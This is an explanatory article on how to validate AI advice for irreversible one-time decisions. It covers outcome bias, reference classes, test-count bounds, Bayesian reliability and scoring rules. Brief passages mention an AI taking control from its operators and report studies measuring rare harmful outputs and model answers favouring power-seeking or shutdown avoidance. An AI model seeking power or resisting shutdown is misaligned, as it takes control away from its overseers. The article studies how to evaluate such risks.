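# Validating AI judgment for decisions that happen only once

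## Why a decision made once cannot be checked like a repeated one

Governments, hospitals and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to advise on decisions, and sometimes to make them. When the same kind of decision comes up every day, people can judge the advice by its results. A bank that has lent to ten thousand people on a system's recommendation can count how many repaid. Other decisions happen only once, such as when a head of government chooses whether to strike in a particular crisis, an engineer starts a physical process that nobody can stop, or a developer releases an AI powerful enough to take control from the people who run it, a case that safety researchers discuss as the first critical try. The system has no record on such a decision beforehand, and the single result comes too late to help. The problem is to find evidence in advance that would justify trusting or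 distrusting the system's judgment.

A *one-time decision* is one with high stakes that nobody can undo or try again under the same conditions. Giving a kidney to a sister is a one-time decision, unlike picking a restaurant, where a bad dinner does little harm and there is another one tomorrow. *Judgment* is the weighing of evidence, chances and values that leads to a choice. A walker uses judgment when she looks at the clouds, puts the chance of rain at 60% and considers how much a soaking would matter. *Validation* means gathering evidence, before a system is used, that its judgment is good enough for a stated purpose. A driving test does this for a learner. The purpose matters because a pass in a small car is poor evidence that the learner can drive an articulated lorry.

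*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in ten of the days to which she gave a 10% chance of rain. A *reference class* is the set of cases that someone treats as similar enough to the present one to base a probability on. An insurer pricing a policy for a fifty-year-old woman uses women of about her age and health, and looks up how many of them die within a year. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases on which people tested a system and the cases on which they use it. A driver who learned in a warm country experiences a similar change when she first drives on an icy road.

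### What one outcome shows

Suppose adviser A gives a government plan a 90% chance of success and adviser B gives it 60%. An onlooker has no idea which adviser to believe. If the government goes ahead, how much should the result shift the onlooker's trust toward one adviser or the other?

The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if A's figure is right divided by its probability if B's figure is right. For a success, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.60, or 1.5 to 1 in favour of A. For a failure, it is 0.10 / 0.40, or 4 to 1 in favour of B. An onlooker who started at even odds would give A a 60% chance of having had the better figure after a success and B an 80% chance after a failure, neither of which is close to conclusive.

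The result can also easily favour the less accurate estimate. If B's 60% is correct, the plan is still more likely to succeed than fail, and success would count in favour of A.

If the same two forecasts were made for each of twenty similar, independent plans, eighteen successes would give odds of about 92 to 1 for A (1.5 to the 18th power, divided by 4 squared). Twelve successes would give about 505 to 1 for B. Each result is still weak evidence by itself, but the ratios multiply, so a track record can provide strong evidence. A one-time decision provides only one ratio. It also leaves the alternative untried, so even a good result doesn't show whether the other choice would have ended just as well at less risk.

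### Good decisions and good results

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces expected utility with the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Expected utility is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while going without it is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the day turns out dry, the walker didn't need the umbrella but still decided well, given what anyone could know that morning.

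Decision analysts regard the distinction between a good decision and a good outcome as elementary. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether other people observe it. In their first of five experiments, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions told them to judge the quality of the thinking. One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died, although nothing else in the case differed.

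Across all seven matched pairs, the gap averaged 0.70 points. This probably understates the effect, because every student saw both versions and many remembered and repeated their first answer. Seven of the eight students the experimenters asked afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but those seven still showed the bias. The sample of twenty people was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered repeat of the experiment with 692 online participants, also found the bias.

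A reader of the medical cases might suspect that the physician knew more than the case described. Baron and Hershey therefore asked 40 participants to judge decisions about gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also gave people lower ratings for refusing a gamble that would have won.

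The fifth experiment most directly addresses whom to trust with the next decision. The 111 participants, all from a class on thinking and decision making, imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card paid each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the student drew first from the mystery deck and then from the ordinary one. After two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let that student decide for them again, and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing student had chosen better, because drawing a black card from the mystery deck was a reason to switch decks, while the winning student switched despite drawing a red card, which was a reason to stay.

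Outcomes still have some value as evidence, and Baron and Hershey name two situations in which it is right to use them. The first is when the person judging does not know what the decision maker knew. A crash, for example, is some sign that the engineers had warnings. The second is when the decision is one of a series, so that each result is evidence about the odds in the next case. The second situation excludes an AI's advice on a one-time decision by definition. How far the first applies depends on record-keeping, because a government that has logged all the information the system had and every probability it gave has little left to infer from the result.

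Luck can also affect tests that look more objective. In *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Helzner (2026) considers an AI that sorts insurance claims into routine ones and ones that need a specialist. The obvious test is to compare its choices with past claims that carry a "correct" label. But if the label depends on whether the claim later became expensive, a careless decision that happened to turn out well is counted as correct. Helzner distinguishes the external question of whether the choices match the labels from the procedural question of whether the system combined probabilities and preferences as a stated standard of good choice requires. An evaluator can ask the procedural question before any outcome exists.

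### Peirce's cards

Judging a decision by the odds at the time assumes that the odds are a good guide even for someone who faces them only once. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce pointed out in 1878 that this assumption is hard to justify. In his example, a person draws one card from either of two packs. One pack has twenty-five red cards and one black, and the other has twenty-five black cards and one red. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery. Everybody would choose the mostly red pack, which gives a 96% chance of happiness. But Peirce held that a probability is the proportion of successes over a long run of cases, and here there is only one draw. A person who draws the black card from that pack is not helped by the fact that most other draws would have been red.

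Peirce answered that nobody can be fully logical while caring only about themselves, because even a lifetime contains a finite number of risks. Only a community that continues without limit of time has a long run, and a person who identifies with that community has a reason to follow a rule that serves it well.

In *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam finds it incredible that altruism could be the reason to follow the odds in a single case. Someone facing torture picks the pack of cards with the better odds to avoid being tortured. Putnam adds that if long-run success were the only reason to be reasonable, people would have less reason to be so as they grew old and had fewer bets left to make. He still thinks that acting on the probabilities is the only rational thing to do in the single case, but he has no further argument for it. He borrows Wittgenstein's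 image of a digger who has reached bedrock and says "this is where my spade is turned".

Levy (2007), in *Baumann on the Monty Hall problem and single-case probabilities*, replies that this gets the order of explanation backwards. Suppose a contestant can play once, either in a game where 99 of 100 doors hide a car or in one where a single door does. The first game is the better choice because of how it is built, and the long-run frequency of wins is a consequence of that same construction. (Levy takes Putnam to hold that neither choice is more rational than the other. Putnam's text says the opposite, but the reply still bears on his claim that no explanation is available.)

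Another defence of maximising expected utility does not rely on frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, according to some theorems, anyone whose preferences obey a few rules of consistency must be maximising expected utility. These theorems apply to single choices as well as repeated ones. Putnam doubts the rules because they require a person to be able to rank any two options, even two completely different ways of life.

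All sides in this dispute draw from the red pack, and all of them know what is in it. For deciding whether to trust an adviser, that common ground matters more than the dispute. Levy's reply is convincing for doors and cards because anyone can count them. The consistency theorems do not establish whether a consistent person's probabilities are any good. In a war or a financial panic, there is no similar set of possibilities to count, so the probability has to come from somewhere else.

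### Which cases count as similar

The probability assigned to a one-time decision comes mostly from other cases, and somebody has to choose which ones. This is the reference class problem, which John Venn described in 1866 and Hans Reichenbach took up in 1949. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, give a familiar example. Of 1,000 people who attended a rodeo, only 10 paid. Among those attending were 10 boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred attended, and he is both a scout and a Canadian. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if he is treated as a member of the crowd, 10% if he is treated as a scout, and about 33% if he is treated as a Canadian.

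(The head-counts in this version happen to give Alfred away. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers where only ten people paid, so the one person who belongs to both groups must have paid. With twenty payers in the crowd the puzzle returns.)

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable data. But as a class gets narrower, it contains fewer cases to draw data from. Alfred is the only Canadian scout at the rodeo, and a class of people identical to him in every respect would contain only him. The philosopher Wesley Salmon asked for a class so uniform that dividing it further would not change the probability, but no finite amount of data can confirm that a class is that uniform.

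*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that treating probabilities as degrees of belief does not avoid the difficulty of choosing a reference class, because a believer still has to decide which facts about the world should constrain the belief. The article draws on Alan Hájek, who argued in 2007 that changing what one means by "probability" does not remove the problem.

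Roth and Tolbert offer the most constructive reply, but their method needs a population of cases, which a one-time decision lacks. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate each patient's chance of returning within weeks, and they fit the data equally well overall but often disagree. The hospital can collect the patients for whom the first model gives a much higher figure than the second. If the first averages 40% for that group and the second 20%, the share who actually return cannot be close to both. At least one model is wrong for that group, and the hospital can correct it and repeat the exercise. Each correction lowers the model's error, so the process soon ends. In Roth and Tolbert's illustration, about 34,000 data points are enough to bring two reasonably good models within five percentage points of each other on 95% of patients. This resolves the disagreement over the population,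 but they stress that the choice of class still makes any single patient's figure somewhat arbitrary.

### A ship in a crisis

In a hypothetical naval crisis between two rival states, one government has intelligence that a freighter nine hours from the rival's main port is carrying anti-ship missiles. A rival frigate is escorting it. The government's AI system reviews the intelligence and advises interception, estimating a 10% chance that the two navies will exchange fire. The government can intercept the freighter or let it pass, and it cannot undo either choice.

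Checking the ten per cent estimate requires a set of similar cases, and different sets might suggest different figures. Navies and coastguards board merchant ships routinely, which might suggest a lower figure. Boardings within sight of a hostile warship are far fewer and might suggest a higher one. Confrontations with this particular rival under its present leader may number two or three, and none has involved this freighter, this frigate and this week's politics.

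Past evidence can still be useful for a decision that happens only once, because every decision shares features with others. Any decision is unique if described fully enough, even a bank's ten-thousandth loan. In Peirce's card draw, only the prize cannot be repeated. A person could test a claim about the pack by repeatedly shuffling it and drawing a card with nothing at stake.

The naval decision also combines judgments with very different amounts of past evidence. There are thousands of past examples of identifying the type of ship under way from radar tracks and satellite images. Crews can run exercises to measure how long a boarding takes. But there are at most a few dozen incidents that show how a rival captain reads a warning shot, and there may be no useful precedent for how the rival's leader would react to public humiliation this week.

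So the value of the AI's record depends on which facts would change the decision. A long and accurate record of identifying cargoes is very useful if the government would drop the whole idea on learning that the freighter carried grain, but it is of little use if the decision depends on whether the rival's leader would retaliate. People have to judge which features matter, and they can get this wrong without noticing. Suppose the AI learned to identify ships from peacetime traffic, in which most vessels broadcast their true positions. In a crisis, captains have reasons to lie, so the task looks the same but the data no longer follow the distribution the AI learned from.

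Without a track record on the decision itself, a government has to look for substitutes:

- test cases with known answers, on which somebody can count the AI's failures;
- forecasts that the AI made about other events, now that the results are in;
- past decisions by people, from whose records somebody might estimate how the AI's choices would have turned out;
- simulations, in which the AI acts in a staged crisis and an umpire or a set of rules determines the consequences;
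- the reasoning itself, which reviewers can examine before anyone knows how things end.

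## How many test cases it takes to rule out a rare failure

The most direct substitute for a track record is a set of test cases with known answers. If the AI fails some of them, the fraction it fails is an estimate of its failure rate. A perfect score is harder to interpret, because a system that passes 300 cases in a row may still fail one time in a thousand.

### Three divided by the number of tests

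Suppose the AI fails each case with the same unknown probability p, and failing one case doesn't change its chance of failing another. It then passes a single case with probability 1 − p and all n cases with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is at least 1%, the probability of passing 300 cases in a row is at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

If a system completes n test cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the rate p at which such a result would have a 5% probability. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Supporting a failure rate under 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without a failure, and supporting a rate under 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one case fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so supporting a rate under 1% would take about 470 cases.

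The 95% describes the test method. A system that fails at least 1% of the time has at most a one in twenty chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. The probability that this particular AI fails less than 1% of the time also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

### When the rule breaks down

The calculation needs independent trials, cases drawn from the conditions of use, and an evaluator who recognises every failure.

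It is easy to write test cases that are not independent without noticing. Suppose a ministry writes 300 crisis scenarios by varying the details of ten historical crises. If the AI tends to get all thirty versions of a crisis right or all thirty wrong, the ministry has in effect ten independent trials rather than 300. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 26% instead of 1%.

The upper limit on the failure rate must be divided by the share of failures that graders catch. If they catch only half, 300 clean cases support "under 2%" instead of "under 1%". With crisis advice, it is often unclear what counts as a failure. If the AI recommends intercepting a freighter and the experts who wrote the scenario would have waited, either side could be wrong, and the outcome of the historical case would not settle it.

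A ministry can reduce both problems with more varied scenarios and better graders. But a one-time decision cannot meet the requirement that test cases come from the conditions of use, because nobody can sample a situation that has not happened yet. The limit also applies only to the average failure rate. An AI that fails on 1 case in 10,000 might fail on every case in which a rival captain broadcasts a false position. If the coming crisis is one of those cases, the limit from 30,000 clean tests could be accurate and still not help the ministry.

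### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so one copy on a test bench would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail. Ten thousand copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which is still too few for a good estimate.

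A requirement of no more than one failure per billion hours is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Even if engineers fix bugs as they appear, testing still takes too long to show that failures are rare enough. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early. The remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failures of an experimental program and extended it to the reliability that flight software requires.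 By that estimate, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, which covers an AI that advises on a single decision. A flight controller handles ten inputs a second, so the chance of failure on each one must be extremely small for the whole flight to be safe. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 16 days. A crisis adviser handles inputs even less often. Suppose a government would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of bad advice and each test case takes a minute. A single copy of the AI could work through 30,000 cases in three weeks.

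The obstacle is therefore the government's lack of 30,000 realistic crises with agreed answers, not computing time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) described the same shift in ordinary software when they returned to their argument two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and the doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. They also objected to readers who credited them with a universal numerical limit, because how much a test can establish depends on the system and the available evidence.

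### How much prior belief has to add

If test results alone cannot justify the claim, the remaining support has to come from what was known before testing. Assessors can use Bayesian statistics to calculate how much prior support they need. They start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revise it as test results come in.

Littlewood and Strigini first considered an assessor who knows nothing in advance. After t₀ hours without a failure, that assessor should give a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. After a thousand hours without a failure, the probability of getting through the next thousand is one half, and the probability of getting through the next million is about one in a thousand. An assessor who wants even odds on a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing has to start out more or less believing that the system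 is that reliable.

A developer's good track record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If a development method has worked in all n earlier projects, and the assessor knew nothing beforehand about how often it works, the expected chance that it works again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini consider this estimate probably optimistic, because it assumes the new product is similar to the old ones.

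Few assessors can defend a complete prior, but many could defend a single statement, such as "I am 50% sure that this system fails no more than once in 100,000 cases". Conservative Bayesian inference starts from such partial statements. The result is the lowest confidence that any prior fitting the statements gives after the tests, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). More detailed statements bring the result closer to that of ordinary Bayesian inference, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

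Suppose the assessor starts out 50% confident that the AI fails less than once in 10,000 cases and wants to reach 95%. The least favourable prior puts half the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other half on a rate just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Each clean test then multiplies the odds in the AI's favour by 0.99999/0.9999, or about 1.00009, so reaching 95% takes about 33,000 clean tests. It would take about 8,300 if the assessor started at 90%, and about 57,000 from 10%.

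After only 300 clean tests, the assessor who started at 50% confidence ends at 50.7%. To end at 95%, the assessor would need to start at 94.9%. Anyone who reports 95% confidence after so few tests is therefore mostly reporting the confidence they had before testing.

If the assessor's only prior statement is "I am 50% sure that the AI meets the requirement", no number of clean tests raises the conservative figure. The least favourable prior then puts half the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and half on a rate just above it, and testing cannot distinguish the two.

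*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, a longer run without failures can lower conservative confidence. An extreme example shows how this can happen. System A fails on 1 case in 20,000, independently. System B fails on 1 kind of scenario in 5,000, and the evaluator has unknowingly drawn every test from a single kind. The chance of passing 100,000 tests without a failure is less than 1% for A and 99.98% for B. The clean run is therefore almost 150 times as likely with B, the system that misses the requirement, as with A.

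### Checking probabilities instead of answers

An AI adviser often gives a probability, such as the 10% chance that two navies exchange fire, and an evaluator then wants to know how well calibrated its probabilities are. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, asks how many cases with known outcomes this takes. In his set-up a model answers questions and states its confidence in each answer. The calibration gap at 90% confidence is the difference between 90% and the share of those answers that are right. The calibration error is the average size of the gap over all the model's answers. Wang's central result is that even the best method of estimating this error will, in the least favourable case, miss it by about

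(Lε/m)^(1/3).

Here m is the number of cases with known outcomes and ε is the model's error rate. L limits how quickly the gap can change with confidence. If L is 1, the gaps at 80% and 90% confidence can differ by at most ten percentage points. The formula leaves out a constant factor, and the proof that no method can do better holds only up to a further logarithmic factor.

The cube root comes from balancing two errors. An evaluator measures the gap by sorting the answers into B bins by stated confidence. Wide bins average together different gaps, which adds an error of up to L/B. Narrow bins contain few answers, which adds noise of about √(εB/m). The total error is smallest when the two are roughly equal, and each is then about (Lε/m)^(1/3). Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

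MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, has 14,042 questions. For a model that gets 16% of them wrong, with L at 1.4, the formula gives an uncertainty of about 0.025 in the model's calibration, compared with about 0.006 in its accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly in accuracy even when the test is too small to show which is better calibrated.

Better models are harder to check in this sense because, as errors become rarer, the uncertainty shrinks more slowly than the error rate. Estimating the calibration error to within ε takes about L/ε² cases. Detecting a uniform gap as large as ε takes only about 1/ε, which is Wang's threshold of m·ε ≈ 1. Below that threshold, the sample contains less than one error on average, so a model that errs at the stated rate and one that errs twice as often will usually both show no errors. The zero-failure rule uses the same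 arithmetic but is stricter, setting m·ε at 3 instead of 1.

| Error rate | Clean tests to support a rate below this | Outcomes to detect a gap this large | Outcomes to estimate calibration error this finely (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 10,000 | about 100 million |

The last two columns give orders of magnitude, since the theory leaves the constants open.

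Wang also claims that far fewer cases are needed when the evaluator chooses them. The evaluator first samples a range of confidence levels to find where the model is overconfident or underconfident, then uses the remaining tests to measure the gap where its direction is clear. This reduces the uncertainty to about √(ε/m), which doesn't depend on L, so about 10,000 cases are needed instead of 100 million. With 2,000 chosen MMLU questions, the estimates for three models were off by 0.008 to 0.009.

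However, the proof of this saving is incomplete. It assumes that a slowly changing gap can stay near zero only over a narrow range of confidence levels, but such a gap could be near zero at every level, leaving its direction unclear throughout. The MMLU result is encouraging, but the general rate remains unproved. Choosing cases also requires outcomes to be available on demand. An examiner can pick questions that a model answers with 90% confidence and look up the answers, but can't create more naval crises to test the model on.

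### Can evidence without outcomes help?

Wang proves that no method can guarantee a good estimate of calibration error without using outcomes. This includes methods people might turn to when outcomes are scarce, such as asking a second AI to grade the first or checking whether the first gives the same answer twice.

The proof compares two possible worlds. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer. In one world it is right 95% of the time, and in the other it is always wrong. The questions, the answers and the stated confidence are identical in both, and so is anything a second AI might say about them. A method that never sees outcomes must return the same number in both worlds. The true calibration errors are 0 and 0.95, so the method misses by at least 0.475 in one of them, however many answers it examines. (Wang puts the minimum at one half when L is at least 1, using a gap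 of a full 1. A model that states 95% confidence cannot have a gap that large, but the argument works just as well with 0.95.)

The abstract of *The Verification Tax* goes further and says that self-evaluation without labels gives "exactly zero information about calibration". The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show this. A method that fails in the worst case may still be informative in the cases an evaluator has reason to expect.

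Suppose an evaluator has known outcomes for many other subjects. A second model often disagreed with the AI in 80% of the subjects where the AI was overconfident, but in only 20% of those where it was well calibrated. If the second model often disagrees in a new subject, that is 4 to 1 evidence for overconfidence, even without any outcomes from that subject. This inference assumes that the pattern carries over to the new subject. Wang's theorem explains why data without outcomes cannot confirm that assumption, but if the assumption is reasonable, the disagreement still provides information about whether the AI is overconfident.

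Sometimes logic alone can show that an AI is miscalibrated. Suppose that in each of a hundred crises it gives 70% to "the frigate will fire" and 70% to "the frigate will not fire." Exactly half of those statements will come true, so its calibration error on them is at least 20 percentage points. A consistency check finds this before any outcome is known. Wang's two worlds cannot both be possible here, because a well-calibrated AI would not have given those answers.

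His experiments do not support the stronger wording either. They tested whether a model's stated confidence predicts the size of its calibration gap, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant. But some used very few data points. One reported correlation of −0.50, with a p-value of 0.67, is what a test on three points would give, and a test that small would miss all but the strongest relationships. In the same experiments, confidence did predict accuracy on MMLU, which is useful to know about an adviser even if its percentages are off.

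### Failures too rare to appear in the tests

Recording only whether a model passes or fails each test discards information. Two models may both refuse a dangerous request even though one had a 1 in 10 chance of complying and the other a 1 in 10 million chance. Some researchers measure these probabilities and extrapolate from them to failures that no test has produced.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast rare failures in models that will receive far more requests in use than in testing. They estimate the probability that each test request triggers the unwanted behaviour, then take the ten riskiest requests and fit a line to how risk grows with rarity. The line's form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. The theory suggests that each tenfold increase in the number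 of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 1 in a million chance of triggering the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −6 and −4, so the factor is two thirds. The riskiest request in 10,000 should then have an exponent of about −2.7, or a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 60.

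They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the large misses involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

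In another experiment, which comes closer to testing judgment, Jones and colleagues gave a model thousands of role descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no role in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not, their forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer in the larger set of roles was off by 0.14 on average. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

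Their forecasts reach at most a thousand times beyond the test set and assume that requests in use resemble those in the test. They therefore suit some one-time decisions better than others. A company releases a powerful model only once, but the model then handles billions of requests, so part of the problem is extrapolating to a larger number of requests. A government facing one crisis has a single request, and the danger is that it resembles none of the earlier ones.

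In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate much smaller probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They asked how often random input would make very small language models choose one particular word or word fragment. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4 billion times. They gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these outputs to occur even once by chance.

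The more accurate approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs that favour the rare output and then corrects for the bias. If the method draws an input a thousand times more often than it would normally occur, each draw counts as a thousandth. The alternative was to extrapolate from the model's internal activity. One version splits the internal state for each input into two parts and pairs each first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real states into more than 4 billion artificial ones. This works well only if the two parts vary independently, and they were not quite independent. On the largest model, the best sampling method was typically off by a factor of about 5, the recombination method by about 9, and a single constant guess by about 14.

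Those figures somewhat overstate how well the methods work. Many of the raw estimates were zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They introduce a proper scoring rule, which is a grading formula that rewards honest estimates. Their rule can handle zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also add a method that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each keep one state in ten lead to an event with a probability of one in a billion.

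The better method depends on how harmful underestimates are compared with overestimates. If they are about equally harmful, the new method beats recombination on two of the three small models and nearly ties on the third. Recombination can do better when underestimates are much worse, because its estimates tend to be too high. Before an irreversible decision, an estimate that errs on the high side may well be better.

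All of these methods need a definition of failure that a computer can apply millions of times. A computer can easily check whether the output contains a particular word. For more complicated failures, Wu and Hilton suggest asking another AI, for instance whether a piece of code contains a bug. The estimate then includes the second AI's mistakes. People can find out how common those mistakes are for code by running the program, but they can't check advice in an unprecedented crisis this way.

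## Scoring an AI's forecasts of rare events

An AI with no record on a one-time decision may still have forecast thousands of other events, such as elections, ceasefires and interest rates, which people can grade once they know the outcomes. A single forecast of 10% is neither right nor wrong, whatever happens, so they need a formula that turns many probabilities and outcomes into one score. The formula must also give the forecaster no reason to misreport its probabilities.

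### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an AI gives a 10% chance that two navies exchange fire, its penalty is 0.01 if they don't and 0.81 if they do. The logarithmic score, or log score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better on both scores, and the log score for the same forecast is about 0.11 if the navies don't exchange fire and 2.30 if they do.

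Scoring forecasts by the plain distance between probability and outcome rewards misreporting. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% expects a penalty of 0.18 for saying so and only 0.10 for saying zero. Forecasters can therefore lower their expected penalty by calling every unlikely event impossible. Under a proper scoring rule, they get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

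To see that the Brier score is proper, let q be the probability that the forecaster believes and p the one that the forecaster states. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q, so any misreport makes the expected score worse. For the log score, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). This slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the penalty is lowest at p = q.

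An average Brier score mixes the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the questions. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe how forecasters separate the two:

average score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate the parts, an evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability and finds the share of events in each group that happened. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and that share. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, so it measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty, which the forecaster can't influence, is b(1 − b), where b is the overall share.

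Suppose an AI gives a 10% probability to 100 events, of which 20 happen, and a 70% probability to another 100, of which 60 happen. Its probabilities are off by 10 percentage points in both groups, so miscalibration is 0.01. Overall, 40% of the events happened, so uncertainty is 0.24. The rates within the two groups, 20% and 60%, each differ from the overall rate by 20 points, so resolution is 0.04. The average score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21.

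An AI can get a low Brier score on rare events without any skill. If 1% of events happen and the AI forecasts 1% every time, it scores 0.0099. That looks far better than 0.21, but the AI has only repeated the base rate, so its resolution is zero. An AI that forecasts 0% every time scores 0.0100, which is almost as good.

### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Suppose the true chance of an attack is 1% in each of many independent situations. One forecaster always says 1% and another always says 0.1%. A government that believed the second would expect one attack in a thousand such situations when it should expect ten.

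| Stated chance | Brier penalty, no attack | Brier penalty, attack | Log penalty, no attack | Log penalty, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

On the Brier score, the accurate forecaster loses a tiny amount whenever nothing happens and gains about 0.018 whenever there is an attack. The average gain is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081 per question. The standard deviation of the gain is 0.00179, about 22 times as large. Averaging over n questions divides the standard deviation by √n, so the average gain reaches two standard errors when √n is about 44, or n is about 1,960. On the log score, the standard deviation is about 16 times the average gain, so about 1,070 questions are enough. Two standard errors is a modest standard, and with exactly these numbers of questions,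 roughly half of such tests would still fall short of it.

Both scores use the same information here, the number of attacks, but they put the tie between the two forecasters at different rates. The Brier score works with differences, so the forecasters tie if attacks occur in 0.55% of cases, halfway between their forecasts of 0.1% and 1%. The log score works with ratios and puts the tie at about 0.39%. Since the true rate is 1%, the observed rate is less likely to fall to 0.39% by chance than to 0.55%, so the log score is more likely to favor the better forecaster. If the true rate were 0.1%, the Brier score would be more likely to do so. The log score therefore needs fewer cases to expose a forecaster who underestimates a danger, which is usually the more harmful mistake.

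The rarer the event, the more questions an evaluator needs to score a forecast of it. To distinguish a forecast of 1 in 100,000 from a true chance of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 198,000 questions with the Brier score or 108,000 with the log score. That means waiting for about twenty events to occur with the Brier score, or eleven with the log score.

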